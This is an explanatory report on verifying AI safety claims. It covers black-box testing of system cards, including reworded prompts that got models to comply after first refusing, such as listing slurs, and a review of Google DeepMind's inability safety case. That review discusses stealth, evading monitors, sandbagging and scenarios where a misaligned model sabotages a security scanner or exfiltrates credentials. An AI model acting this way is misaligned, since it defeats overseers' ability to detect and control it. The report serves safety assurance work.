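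In another of their experiments, giving the models a list of the relevant facts didn't consistently improve the models' verdicts, but explaining how the facts fit together often did. This suggests that people could help with a system card by writing out the argument step between a test result and a conclusion before asking a language model to check it.

These experiments used news, social media, encyclopaedia articles and scientific evidence, not system cards. Cards are longer, often depend on other documents and contain many judgements about risk, so the error rates could be quite different. Newer models may also do better. A good test would be to run a language model on a card that people have already coded, such as the GPT-5 card, and report separately how many claims it missed and how many unsupported claims it accepted. Until someone does this, it makes sense to let the model suggest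 claims and find passages, and have people assign verdicts on any claim a release depends on.

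## Testing claims on the released model

A claim register shows whether a developer's published evidence supports its claims. Anyone who can use the model can also check some of the claims directly by sending it prompts and reading the responses. This is called black-box testing because the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

A person could test a smoke alarm in much the same way. Suppose the manufacturer claims on the packaging that the alarm sounds within 30 seconds of smoke reaching it and that every unit is inspected. Burning some toast would test the first claim but not the second. If the alarm stayed silent, the owner should check that the toast had smoked before concluding that the alarm was faulty.

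In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of test to system cards. They call their method LEST, short for LLM Evaluation through Specification-driven Testing. It has six steps:

1. Decide whether prompts could produce evidence about the claim.
2. Choose prompts that exercise the behaviour in the claim.
3. Choose an oracle, the rule that decides whether a response counts for or against the claim.
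4. Vary the prompts, since a model may refuse a request in one wording and comply with it in another.
5. Have people check every apparent failure.
6. Trace the confirmed failures back to the claims they contradict.

### Choosing the claims, the prompts and the oracle

Under LEST's rules, a claim isn't testable by prompts if it concerns one component in isolation, such as a filter, or a process that users can't observe. Otherwise, it is testable if it contains a measurable rate or if some prompt could objectively confirm or contradict it. The rule about rates is generous, because an outsider without the developer's prompts can only measure the rate on different prompts.

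*BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), a study of whether models follow written policies, uses a narrower rule. It tests a requirement only if a model could follow or break it in a single response or tool call. Of 1,003 requirements in eleven documents, 489 met this condition. The share was 68% for OpenAI's and Anthropic's published specifications for model behavior, but only 25% for rules on financial conduct. Regulations mostly place duties on companies, even when the duty concerns what a model tells people.

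The next step is to find prompts whose responses can show whether the claim holds. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 reports that the model reliably declined to diagnose users with an eating disorder. To check this, the tester needs conversations in which users describe their symptoms and ask what is wrong with them. A request for tips on hiding an eating disorder is on the same topic, but a refusal wouldn't show whether the model diagnoses people.

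Refusal would also be the wrong oracle for that claim, because the model can give a helpful answer without making a diagnosis. The table shows suitable oracles for three claims.

| Claim | What counts against it | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 reliably declines to diagnose users with an eating disorder | It tells users that they have one more often than an agreed rate | It lists warning signs and suggests seeing a doctor |
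| Opus 4.8 gets 99.9% of BBQ's ambiguous questions right | Its score is clearly lower when the tester repeats BBQ with the same settings | It gets one question wrong |
| Models occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts without extensive jailbreaks | They refuse every attempt in a very large test | They comply with one attempt |

The claim about extreme misuse is an example from Moshood and colleagues. It predicts compliance, so a tester who automatically counted compliance as a failure would reach the wrong verdict.

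A program can score BBQ because it has an answer key, but many safety claims can't be tested against one. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) explains that often the only way to find out whether an output is right is to redo the work or make a laborious judgement about its meaning. Testers usually give this job to another language model. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), automated judges are better at identifying explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

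The choice of judge can also change the result. Rhodes and Singer had two other judges score the same stored responses. The ranking of the models stayed the same, but one model's score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. A claim that one model follows a policy better than another is therefore easier to check than a claim that a model scores 0.80. *SpecEval* (2025) tested developers' models against their own specifications, and in the main comparison each company's model judged its own responses. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64, but the gaps may partly reflect how lenient the judges were.

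### The LEST study of two system cards

Moshood and colleagues tried LEST on the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, covering three areas: mental health and self-harm, harmful and violent content, and fairness and bias. Software extracted 178 candidate statements from the relevant sections, and three researchers decided which were safety claims. The test prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark of 440 unsafe requests. The researchers kept 97 that fitted the three areas and that a safe model should refuse.

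| Stage | Claims left | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Safety claims | 56 | The other 122 statements weren't claims |
| Testable by prompts | 29 | 18 concerned internal behaviour or an evaluation process that outsiders can't repeat, 6 concerned a component in isolation, and no prompt could settle the other 3 |
| Covered by at least one benchmark prompt | 17 | The chosen prompts didn't exercise the other 12 |
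| Also suited to a refusal oracle | 9 | Compliance wouldn't count against the other 8 |
| Contradicted | 6 | The researchers found no confirmed failure for the other 3 |

A tester who ran the 97 prompts and reported a high refusal rate would have tested only 9 of the 56 claims by a suitable rule. Moshood and colleagues list claims without a suitable prompt as "not covered" and the last three claims as "no counterexample observed", but neither label means that a claim is true.

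Prompts could test 20 of the 31 claims from the Opus 4.8 card and 9 of the 25 from the GPT-5.5 card. All the GPT-5.5 claims concerned harmful and violent content, while two thirds of the Opus 4.8 claims concerned mental health. The 56 claims aren't a complete count even for these areas, because the software found only 10 of the 15 relevant sections. The researchers checked the five missed sections and found no claims that could be tested by seeing whether the model refuses.

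The three researchers agreed least on which claims a refusal could test. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two readers, was 0.46, compared with 0.91 on which statements were claims. Another team might therefore find a similar list of claims but test a different set of them.

### From 312 apparent failures to 19

Opus 4.8 refused 94 of the 97 original prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 93. The researchers' software then produced 1,836 variants by making small wording changes, paraphrasing, or changing the group of people mentioned. Three automated judges voted on whether each response was a refusal. They flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original prompt but complied with a variant.

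The researchers read all 312. They first asked whether the variant was still a harmful request of the same kind:

- In 159 cases, it wasn't.
- In 88 cases, it was.
- In 47 cases, they found the variant unclear.
- In 18 cases, they couldn't reach a majority.

They then read the responses to the 135 variants that were harmful or unclear and asked whether the model had really complied. It had not complied in 94 cases. Another 13 were unclear and 9 had no majority, which left 19 confirmed failures, or 6.1% of the 312. Even if all 40 cases without a clear verdict were failures, the total would be 59, or 19%.

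The researchers also checked a sample of 150 variants and found that 89% kept the harmful intent, compared with only 28% of the apparent failures. The share is lower among the apparent failures because a good model *should* comply when a rewording accidentally makes a request harmless, and the judges flag those answers as failures. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 variants are harmless and the model answers all of them. If it also complies with 1% of the 900 harmful ones, the judges will flag 109 cases, of which only nine are real failures. Checking a random sample of the prompts therefore isn't enough, and the tester has to check the prompts behind the apparent failures.

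Automated judges make other predictable mistakes. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, people checked 500 of a judge's verdicts and found 43 false alarms and three missed failures. In every false alarm, the model had clearly refused and then offered harmless related content, such as advice on prevention. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares judges with 6,442 human-verified samples, concludes that some popular attacks appear successful more because of judges' false alarms than because of weaknesses in the models.

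OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the model a score of 0.868 for avoiding hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and reports in a footnote that the low score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies permit such translations. Anyone who quoted the score without the footnote would report a decline in safety that the test didn't show.

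The share of genuine failures varies a lot between studies, so testers can't assume that 6% of flagged failures are genuine. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) tested models on language tasks by comparing the answers they gave to related inputs. About 60% of the 937 apparent failures checked by hand were genuine.

Moshood and colleagues checked only the responses that the judges had flagged, so they may have missed some failures. Reading a random sample of the responses marked as refusals would show how often they did. This check would matter most for claims with no counterexample, because one missed failure could change the verdict.

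### Tracing 19 failures to six claims

Four of the six claims that Moshood and colleagues count as contradicted must depend on just one of the 19 failures. Those four claims concern mental health, and the study's tables show only one confirmed failure by Opus 4.8 in that area. If the researchers misjudged that response, only two contradicted claims remain. The researchers agreed only moderately when validating failures, with a kappa of 0.56.

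At least ten of the 19 failures contradict no claim in the study. Six are responses by Opus 4.8 to requests for harmful or violent content, which the researchers couldn't trace to either of the two claims the study covered in that area. Four are fairness failures by GPT-5.5, for which the researchers had identified no fairness claims. These responses are still worth reporting to the developers, but they don't show that anything in the system cards is false.

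### A BBQ result and a request for slurs

A fifth contradiction, the study's main example, concerns a sentence about BBQ, the test of social stereotypes. On BBQ questions that contained enough information to answer, Opus 4.8 was right 72.1% of the time, down from 81.3% for Opus 4.7. About 97% of its wrong answers were "cannot be determined". Anthropic attributed the errors to over-refusal rather than bias, writing that the model abstains on questions it could answer, "which reduces informativeness but does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs."

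Moshood and colleagues tested this claim by asking Opus 4.8 for slurs to use against Black people, and it refused. They then asked which slurs would be used against Asian Americans. The model listed some and suggested that the list could be useful for education or content moderation. It did the same in four more runs. They argue that the list contradicts the end of Anthropic's sentence, which they take to mean that the model doesn't produce unfair or stereotyped outputs.

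In context, however, "which" refers to the model's abstaining. Anthropic claims that declining to answer BBQ questions doesn't produce stereotyped outputs. The response answers a different kind of request, so it can't refute that claim. The researchers' quotation omits the sentence's opening words, "This reflects over-refusal rather than bias", which make the narrower reading clearer.

The variant also may not have kept the intent of the original. The original is a request for slurs to use against people, while a content moderator might reasonably ask which slurs people will use. The researchers judged that the harmful intent remained, but a different panel could disagree. Because both the wording and the group changed, the two responses don't show that Opus 4.8 protects one group better than the other.

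The researchers' reading is still understandable. Anthropic put a test result, an explanation and a reassuring phrase about outputs into one bundled sentence, and someone skimming the card could take the last part as a general assurance. The list of slurs is reasonable evidence against such an assurance. Anthropic could have prevented the dispute with wording like this:

> On BBQ questions with enough information to answer, about 97% of Opus 4.8's wrong answers were "cannot be determined", and its bias score was −1.37%. We ran the test without thinking or a system prompt. The test does not measure how the model responds to open-ended prompts, such as requests for slurs.

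Anthropic could have made the broader claim by writing, "Opus 4.8 refuses to list slurs against any ethnic group, whatever the stated purpose." The response about Asian Americans would then have refuted it, with no need to argue about scope or intent.

Without the BBQ claim, the study contradicts five claims. Four of the contradictions rest on the one mental health response, and the fifth rests on at most seven responses by GPT-5.5. These weaknesses don't undermine the method, because tracing failures back to claims revealed them.

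### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a tester sends a model 97 harmful requests and it refuses them all. If the requests are independent and representative of those that users make, and the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)⁹⁷. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁹⁷ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/97) ≈ 3.0%

If a model passes a test of 100 prompts without a failure, its failure rate could still be about 3%. If users made a million such requests a month, that would be 30,000 failures. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence.

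| Representative prompts with no failures | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 97 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

In the LEST study, Opus 4.8 complied with three of the 97 prompts and GPT-5.5 with four. If the prompts had been a representative sample, the upper limits on the models' compliance rates would have been about 7.8% and 9.2%.

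Variants of the same prompt aren't independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request is likely to refuse the others. The 1,836 variants came from only 87 of the original prompts. If a model had refused all the variants, the formula would give a limit of 0.16% if each variant were counted as independent. If all the variants of a prompt always got the same result, the test would amount to 87 prompts, and the limit would be 3.4%.

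Responses also vary when a tester repeats the same prompt. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of the small model Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict from 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts. Using three runs raised agreement to 95%.

Finding rare failures takes many more runs. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested 5,694 prompts on two small open models. Of the prompts that produced no failure in five runs, 16.0% on one model and 3.8% on the other produced at least one in a separate set of 150 runs. We would expect this if some prompts fail only occasionally. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing five runs, but a 78% chance of failing at least once in 150.

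The extra runs hardly changed the overall failure rate, which went from 7.50% to 7.54% for the first model and stayed at 0.63% for the second. A tester with a limited budget should therefore use more prompts when checking a claim about a rate. Repeating the most worrying prompts makes more sense when the claim is that a model *never* does something.

### Why chosen prompts don't give a rate in use

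Benchmark designers choose prompts for their difficulty or range of topics, not for how often users send them. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 show how much this choice can affect the measured rate of policy violations. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, 17.8% of the model's outputs broke the company's harassment policy. OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 generate a new final response to conversations representative of recent traffic, and estimated that about 0.056% of responses would potentially break the same policy, roughly 300 times lower.

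Both figures can be right, because the higher one is for hard cases and the lower one is for a mix of conversations in which few people ask for anything abusive. Neither shows how often the model complies when someone asks for help harassing a person. OpenAI cautions that its method for estimating rates in use is experimental and sometimes has significant biases.

Mutated prompts are even less representative, because the tester creates them to search for failures. The LEST results for Opus 4.8 can produce three very different percentages:

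- 8 of 1,798 eligible variants led to a confirmed failure (0.4%).
- 6 of 84 original prompts had at least one variant that did (7.1%).
- The study counts 5 of 8 tested claims as contradicted (63%).

None of these figures measures how often the model fails in use. Testing more variants of each prompt would probably raise the second and third figures even if the model stayed the same, because the model would have more chances to fail on each prompt.

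A tester can refute the claim that a model always refuses a certain kind of request by choosing a prompt that gets it to comply, however unusual the wording. But one confirmed failure is only weak evidence against the claim that the model complied with fewer than 0.1% of such requests in July. To check the second claim, the tester needs a random sample of July's requests, which normally only the developer has.

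### Claims that prompts can't settle

Many claims are about what happened inside a company or a model. Prompting the released model can't show whether a committee approved the release or whether the developer removed certain data before training. It also provides limited evidence about a model's aims. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present or set bounds on how biased a model is. But they argue that ruling out a hidden objective takes evidence from inside the model, since a model could hide the objective throughout testing.

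Outsiders also can't query every version that a developer tests. Anthropic had a helpful-only version of Opus 4.8, which had less training to refuse harmful requests, run a simulated campaign to discourage people from voting. It met 73.3% of the success criteria, while the released model refused almost immediately. An outsider could check the released model's refusal but not the helpful-only version's score.

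Safeguards can differ even between users of the same model. Anthropic sent Opus 4.8 potentially risky requests about disordered eating. Through the API, which developers use to build the model into their own products, 2.0% of responses weren't harmless. On claude.ai, where Anthropic adds a system prompt, the figure was 0.2%. Moshood and colleagues didn't supply a system prompt, so the mental health response behind four of their contradictions doesn't show what a claude.ai user would have received. A tester should use the service the claim is about or, if the claim doesn't specify one, report the service and settings used.

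The model may also have changed since the developer wrote the card. When OpenAI compares GPT-5.5 with earlier models, it tests their latest versions and warns that the scores may differ from those published at launch. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that none of the nine developers it studied offered a way to confirm that a response came from the model the developer had evaluated. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that users could request, but users still had to trust that the weights, system prompt and filters matched those in the evaluation.

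Using the same model name in two tests doesn't guarantee that both tests use the same model. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while changing the model behind it in ten documented releases. Results can also depend on which company hosts the model. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, adds content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Testers can reduce the problem by requesting a dated version where one exists, recording the date of each test and rerunning a fixed set of prompts later. Different responses suggest that something has changed, but they don't show what. Hosts can provide better evidence by identifying each deployment by a hash of its contents, as Replicate does, so that testers can confirm they are using the same files as before.

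Contracts and usage policies restrict testing too. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that forbid benchmarking or could be used to discourage it. Rhodes and Singer left out 88 of their 489 testable rules because testing them required asking for content that the developers prohibit. An independent tester who respects these policies can check whether a model diagnoses eating disorders, but may need the developer's permission to check whether it refuses to help with a weapon.

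## Reviewing the argument of a safety case

A reviewer can confirm every result in a safety case and still have no good reason to accept its conclusion. Suppose a landlord argues that his tenants would escape a fire because the smoke alarm in the hall sounded in ten monthly tests. His log is accurate, but one tenant sleeps in the attic behind a heavy door, and nobody has checked whether she can hear the alarm from there. More tests in the hall wouldn't fix the argument, because the fault is in the inference from the test results to the claim about the tenants.

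In an April 2026 review, Barrett and colleagues looked for faults of this kind in Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They mostly accepted the test scores but questioned what conclusions the scores could support.

### Defeaters and counter-cases

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. The landlord's argument could face all three kinds:

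- *Against the claim:* a tenant slept through the alarm during a real fire last year.
- *Against the evidence:* the landlord filled in the log for March while he was abroad.
- *Against the step:* the attic tenant may not hear an alarm in the hall.

"Fires are unpredictable" is too general to be a useful defeater. It applies to every house, and the landlord could do nothing to answer it.

The landlord can respond to the attic problem by fitting a second alarm, measuring how loud the first one is upstairs, or narrowing his claim to the tenants on the ground floor. If some doubt remains, which safety engineers call a residual doubt, he can estimate the risk and explain why it is acceptable.

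A counter-case is an argument, with its own claims and evidence, that a safety case hasn't established its conclusion. The attic tenant might write this one:

- Claim: The tests don't show that I would wake up in a fire.
  - Argument: An alarm wakes people only if it is loud enough where they sleep.
  - Evidence: During the last test, a sound meter beside my bed read 45 decibels, which is quieter than ordinary conversation.

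She only has to show that the landlord's tests don't settle the matter, not that a fire is likely or that she would sleep through it.

Some researchers have suggested that reviewers of frontier AI should also read a "risk case", which sets out the dangers of a system. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence and other authorities have considered and rejected risk cases, which were originally proposed as a replacement for safety cases. This objection doesn't apply to counter-cases, because a counter-case responds to a particular safety case and would make no sense without it.

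### The argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't scheme

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the safety case in 2025, in a paper on tests of stealth and situational awareness. Their inability argument is that even if Gemini 2.5 Pro had harmful aims of its own, it couldn't cause severe harm by pursuing them covertly. The company therefore didn't have to prove that the model's aims were good, which would have been much harder.

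As the reviewers describe it, the argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running. If H is severe harm, S is stealth and A is awareness, the argument is:

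H → (S ∧ A)

¬S ∨ ¬A

therefore ¬H

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a reviewer who wants to reject it has to find fault with one of them.

The first premise depends partly on a comparison with employees. Google DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. A model under similar oversight would therefore need to be as stealthy as those people to succeed.

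For the second premise, Google ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one of each. In the stealth test, the model answers customer support tickets and can work faster by breaking the rules. A separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so the model must work out how to avoid detection to get the best score. In the awareness test, the model's settings limit the length of its output. It can complete a long task only by noticing the limit and changing the settings.

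The reviewers praise the case for its clear structure and thoughtful tests, and Google DeepMind for making those tests public. They also find the company unusually open about the case's weaknesses. Google DeepMind had already noted ten of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' final list. For example, it had acknowledged that a model might act faster than people can supervise it or underperform on purpose in tests, and that the company might have economic reasons to weaken oversight.

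### Purpose, scope and system

The reviewers first asked which decision the case supported, but they couldn't tell. They listed 14 possible purposes, from justifying a deployment to heading off regulation. The purpose affects how strict a review should be, because a sketch for other researchers can leave unsolved some problems that a company would have to solve before relying on the argument.

Barrett and colleagues then found that the case doesn't define "severe harm". In another paper, Google DeepMind had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left it to society to set the exact threshold. Barrett and colleagues reply that the company must state what scale of harm its case covers until society agrees on a threshold. For their review, they counted a single incident as severe if it caused losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths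 or thousands of casualties.

The top claim was also broader than the argument for it. In the diagram, the claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". In the text, Google DeepMind mostly discusses harm from scheming and describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of it. The reviewers understood that the company had deliberately chosen the broader wording because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. That assumption makes the case partly a control argument, so it needs evidence that the oversight works.

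The reviewers also could not tell which system the case covered. "AI model" might mean the model alone, or the model with its tools, memory and guardrails. "Internal deployment" might mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers therefore wrote their own description of a typical system. Its eleven components include memory, access controls, monitors and the people who approve the model's work.

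The reviewers overstate the gap when they write that Google DeepMind tested only one of the eleven components, the language model itself, because they also describe the awareness tests as running the model as an agent on a Linux computer. They have better support for their narrower criticism that most of the tests lasted a single session and so couldn't show what a model might learn about its surroundings from notes it had kept for weeks.

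### Routes to severe harm

A reviewer who reads only the developer's list of dangers may miss the same dangers the developer missed. Barrett and colleagues therefore worked out their own risk pathways, the routes by which a model inside Google could cause severe harm.

In one scenario, a misaligned model that helps maintain security software edits a scanner so that it skips certain files. The change is small and passes review. Months later, a more capable model exploits the blind spot. The reviewers think the first model would probably need situational awareness but not top human-level stealth, because people can't carefully check all the code AI systems write.

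In another scenario, a safety researcher setting up a test environment mistakenly gives an agent a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The agent finds credentials, sends them outside the company and establishes itself there. The reviewers judge that stealth and awareness would help the agent do this but aren't necessary. They also describe a route that doesn't require a misaligned model, in which staff hand over more and more work to AI until nobody understands the code well enough to notice a serious fault.

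These examples don't all challenge the same claims. The over-reliance example challenges the claim that the model could not cause severe harm, but it falls outside a claim limited to scheming. The scanner example challenges both claims because the sabotage is deliberate and covert. However, the reviewers rated its plausibility as only low to moderate, though rising, and that rating was a judgement rather than a measurement.

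The pathways also helped the reviewers decide how much evidence to demand. The possible harm was severe, many people could be exposed to it, and nobody knew how easily staff could stop it once it had begun. In the car or aviation industry, a system with these risks would face the strictest safety requirements.

### Does severe harm require both abilities?

Two reviewers each examined one branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work. Many of their objections concern the first premise. For example, a model might need little situational awareness if an employee pasted a description of the company's network into its prompt. A model with little stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight, or cause harm openly if the people around it approved of what it was doing.

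The reviewers also looked for cases in which people had caused great harm under ordinary oversight. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after deploying faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. In both incidents, a mistake reached a powerful system and the usual controls failed to stop it, even though there was no sophisticated concealment.

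The CrowdStrike outage contradicts the premise as worded in Google DeepMind's diagram, that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". The Knight Capital incident doesn't, because its losses were less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. It would contradict the premise under a lower threshold, which shows why the case needed to define "severe harm".

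The accidental outage is relevant to sabotage because company reviewers who let an honest mistake through might also let through a deliberate one that looked the same. Google DeepMind could object that a saboteur, unlike a careless engineer, has to hide an intention, but disguising sabotage as a mistake may take less stealth than the best human saboteurs have. A saboteur would still need to know which mistake would do enormous damage, since most faulty updates do very little. The outage therefore casts doubt on the need for top human-level stealth, but it doesn't show that a model with ordinary skills could cause such an outage on purpose.

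Google DeepMind cited two works as expert consensus that a misaligned model needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm, but they gave this premise only limited support. The reviewers conclude that the cited literature shows that awareness is relevant to safety and comes in degrees, but not that "basic" awareness is the minimum for severe harm. One of the two works also discusses failures that require no awareness, such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training is scored. According to the diagram, "threat modelling and examples" support the premise about human oversight, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.

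They also object that the second premise requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities. Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident that a model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks awareness. If these judgements are independent, she should be 96% confident that it lacks at least one (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). But a model that deliberately underperforms could invalidate both sets of tests at once, so her confidence could be as low as 80%.

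Barrett and colleagues recommend arguing that the model lacks both abilities. If the first premise is true, lacking either one is enough for the conclusion. But if severe harm turns out to require only one of the abilities, a model that lacks both still can't cause harm by that route. The stronger claim is harder to support, though. If the judgements are independent, the same figures would give the reviewer only 64% confidence in it.

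### Weighing the test results

Accurate test results can be weak evidence if a dangerous model would probably have produced the same results. The reviewers' method, Assurance 2.0, measures the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio. This ratio was 9.9 for the negative swab from the baker's mixer.

Take the claim C that a model lacks a dangerous level of stealth, and the evidence E that it failed a stealth test. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds, so that P(C) is 0.5. Her confidence after seeing the result should then be

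P(C | E) = P(E | C) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C)).

| Chance of failing the test without dangerous stealth | Chance of failing the test with dangerous stealth | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the model lacks dangerous stealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% |

The model fails the test in both rows. In the first row, a dangerously stealthy model would often fail too, so the reviewer's confidence rises only from 50% to 60%. In the second, such a model would rarely fail, so her confidence rises to 90%.

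Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, could turn the second row into the first. Suppose a stealthy model would fail the test 10% of the time if it did its best, but has a 56% chance of failing on purpose. Its total chance of failure is then 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.1 ≈ 0.6. Google DeepMind acknowledged that sandbagging could undermine its results, but the reviewers found no argument for ruling it out and no measures against it.

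Running more tests helps much less if they all measure the same ability. Nine of the eleven awareness tests depend on whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file. The other two concern repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs, so the reviewers estimate that the eleven tests are equivalent to about three independent ones. If each test had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, eleven independent failures would raise confidence from 50% to about 99% (1.5¹¹ ≈ 86.5), but three would raise it only to about 77% (1.5³ ≈ 3.4).

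The reviewers rated the evidence in words, on a five-point scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, instead of publishing numbers like these. They considered the probabilities too subjective and the tests too closely related. A precise total also wouldn't resolve their main doubts, which were whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use.

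| Ability | Claim with moderate support | Claim with only weak support |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't robustly show top human-level stealth on the company's tasks | It lacks the top human-level stealth that would matter in deployment |
| Situational awareness | Current models don't reliably show the specific behaviours that these tasks measure | They lack the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment |

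The claims about stealth are supported mostly by two of the five tests, one where the model has to hide evidence of its actions and one where it has to get prohibited content past a monitoring system. Poor results on the customer support test are harder to interpret, because a model could also fail it by planning badly. A fourth test, of whether a model can sway people's decisions, slightly supports the opposite conclusion. According to the reviewers, models succeeded without detection in 35–56% of cases.

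A claim that matched this evidence would be much narrower than the one in the diagram. Google DeepMind could have written something like this invented version, with the missing details in square brackets:

> In our tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, running as an agent with [named tools], did worse than [human baseline] at covering its tracks and evading a monitor. We did not test for deliberate underperformance. The results do not show whether the model would have these abilities with persistent memory or other tools.

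Two team members did the weighing and found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful". They suggest that other reviewers try it if they have time. The part of the method most worth keeping is the question of whether a dangerous model would probably have failed the test too, which reviewers can ask quickly and without any numbers.

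### Doubts that nobody had resolved

Google DeepMind described the defeaters it had found as important but still expected its safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers assume the company considered the remaining risks acceptable. But it neither estimated those risks nor explained why they were acceptable, so a decision-maker would have no basis for agreeing.

The reviewers suggested ways to deal with many of the defeaters. The table gives five examples.

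| Defeater | Who raised it | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| A model may act too fast for people to supervise it | Google DeepMind | A lower stealth threshold, or better evidence that oversight works on AI agents |
| The company may weaken oversight to save money | Google DeepMind | A case limited to a setting with named safeguards, and void without them |
| The stealth tests may not resemble sabotage of code or research | Google DeepMind | More varied tests, or an argument for why the results carry over |
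| The deployed system may supply information or steps that the model couldn't manage alone | The reviewers | New thresholds based on what the whole system can see and do |
| Most of the awareness tests measure one ability | The reviewers | Tests with persistent memory, several sessions and information in prompts |

Barrett and colleagues advise that, for each defeater that remains in a completed safety case, someone should assess the risk, communicate it and accept it. The company could then proceed despite a doubt, but a named board or manager would have to know about the doubt and take responsibility for it. This rule is more practical than their advice elsewhere that a completed case should have no defeaters, which, taken literally, would rule out almost any case about a new technology.

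Because so many defeaters were still open, the reviewers didn't estimate their overall confidence in the top claim. That was sensible, since a percentage would have suggested that the argument was complete and only its evidence was uncertain.

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers combined their strongest objections into three counter-cases. None of them argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro will cause severe harm.

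*The tests can't support the conclusion.* This counter-case contains six arguments, including sandbagging, the similarity of the awareness tests and the lack of any other type of evidence. Any one of them would be enough if it were strong. The reviewers criticised Google DeepMind for a similar "either will do" structure, but their own use of it is fair, because a safety case fails if even one serious objection succeeds.

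One of the six arguments is that testing a model from the outside can't provide the assurance usually expected of systems that could cause severe harm. The reviewers put the required probability of failure at around one in a billion. A tester would need about three billion representative trials without a failure to show this, using the approximate rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials. The comparison isn't exact, because a capability test measures whether a model can do something at all, not how often a system fails in use. But it shows why safety engineers look for other evidence, such as formal analysis and records of how a system was designed.

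*The case relies too much on human oversight.* Google DeepMind didn't specify who reviews the model's work, who can stop it or how quickly. Many copies of a model can make the same mistake at the same time, which employees rarely do, and people who see hundreds of alerts start to ignore them. If AI systems help write the monitoring software, the oversight isn't independent of the systems it checks. The company could answer much of this counter-case by describing its oversight and publishing evidence of how well it catches simulated sabotage.

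*Tests of the product aren't enough.* The reviewers say a developer also needs to show how it controls updates, protects its testing software from interference, makes safety decisions and ensures that its staff are competent. Feakins and colleagues make a similar objection, that a safety case should draw on the whole of development. The reviewers' objection is a good reason not to approve a deployment based on the paper alone, but it doesn't show that Google DeepMind lacks these processes. The company might have left them out because the paper was about tests.

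### Cost and fairness of the review

Six people worked on the review for about one day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months. Even working full time, they would have needed about three weeks. A developer that releases models every few weeks couldn't have each one reviewed this way from scratch without slowing its releases.

A shorter review might have found many of the same problems, since team members, especially those with experience of AI and safety assurance, noted a lot of them when they first read the case. Barrett and colleagues add that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing system description and risk analysis. Future reviewers could save time by making sure the purpose, definitions and system are clear before weighing the evidence. For the next model, they could then concentrate on what had changed.

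Google DeepMind clarified the top claim before the project and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers report no response from the company to their findings. Some of their objections might therefore have had simple answers. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. This is a good way to counter a developer's bias towards its own argument, but it can produce a long list of faults without showing which matter most.

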